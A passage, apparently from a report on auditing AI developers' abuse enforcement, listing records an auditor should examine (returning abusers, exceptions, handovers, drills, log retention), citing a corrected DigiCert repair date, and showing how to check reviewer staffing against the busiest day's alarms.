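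- **Returning abusers:** which suspended deployers the developer later found under another name, and how it looked for them.
- **Exceptions:** who asked for extra time, who approved it, when it expired and what the account could do until then.
- **Handovers:** when the developer sent a case to a cloud provider or received one, and when the other company answered.
- **Drills:** the full results, including failures, and proof that the developer fixed the problems it found.
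- **Log retention:** how far back the developer could search on the day it began each investigation.

The auditor should also check the promised repairs. DigiCert's incident report listed only one repair, a system for telling customers' software to replace certificates early, and first gave its due date as 19 January 2038. The company corrected this to December 2024 after a commenter noticed. An auditor can test whether such a repair works by repeating the drill that exposed the problem.

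Finally, the auditor should calculate how many reviewers the developer would need on its busiest recorded day, using the number of alarms that day and the developer's measured review time. If the developer would need 69 reviewers and employs 14, it can't meet a one-day deadline for every alarm, even if it met the deadline in every case during a quiet year.
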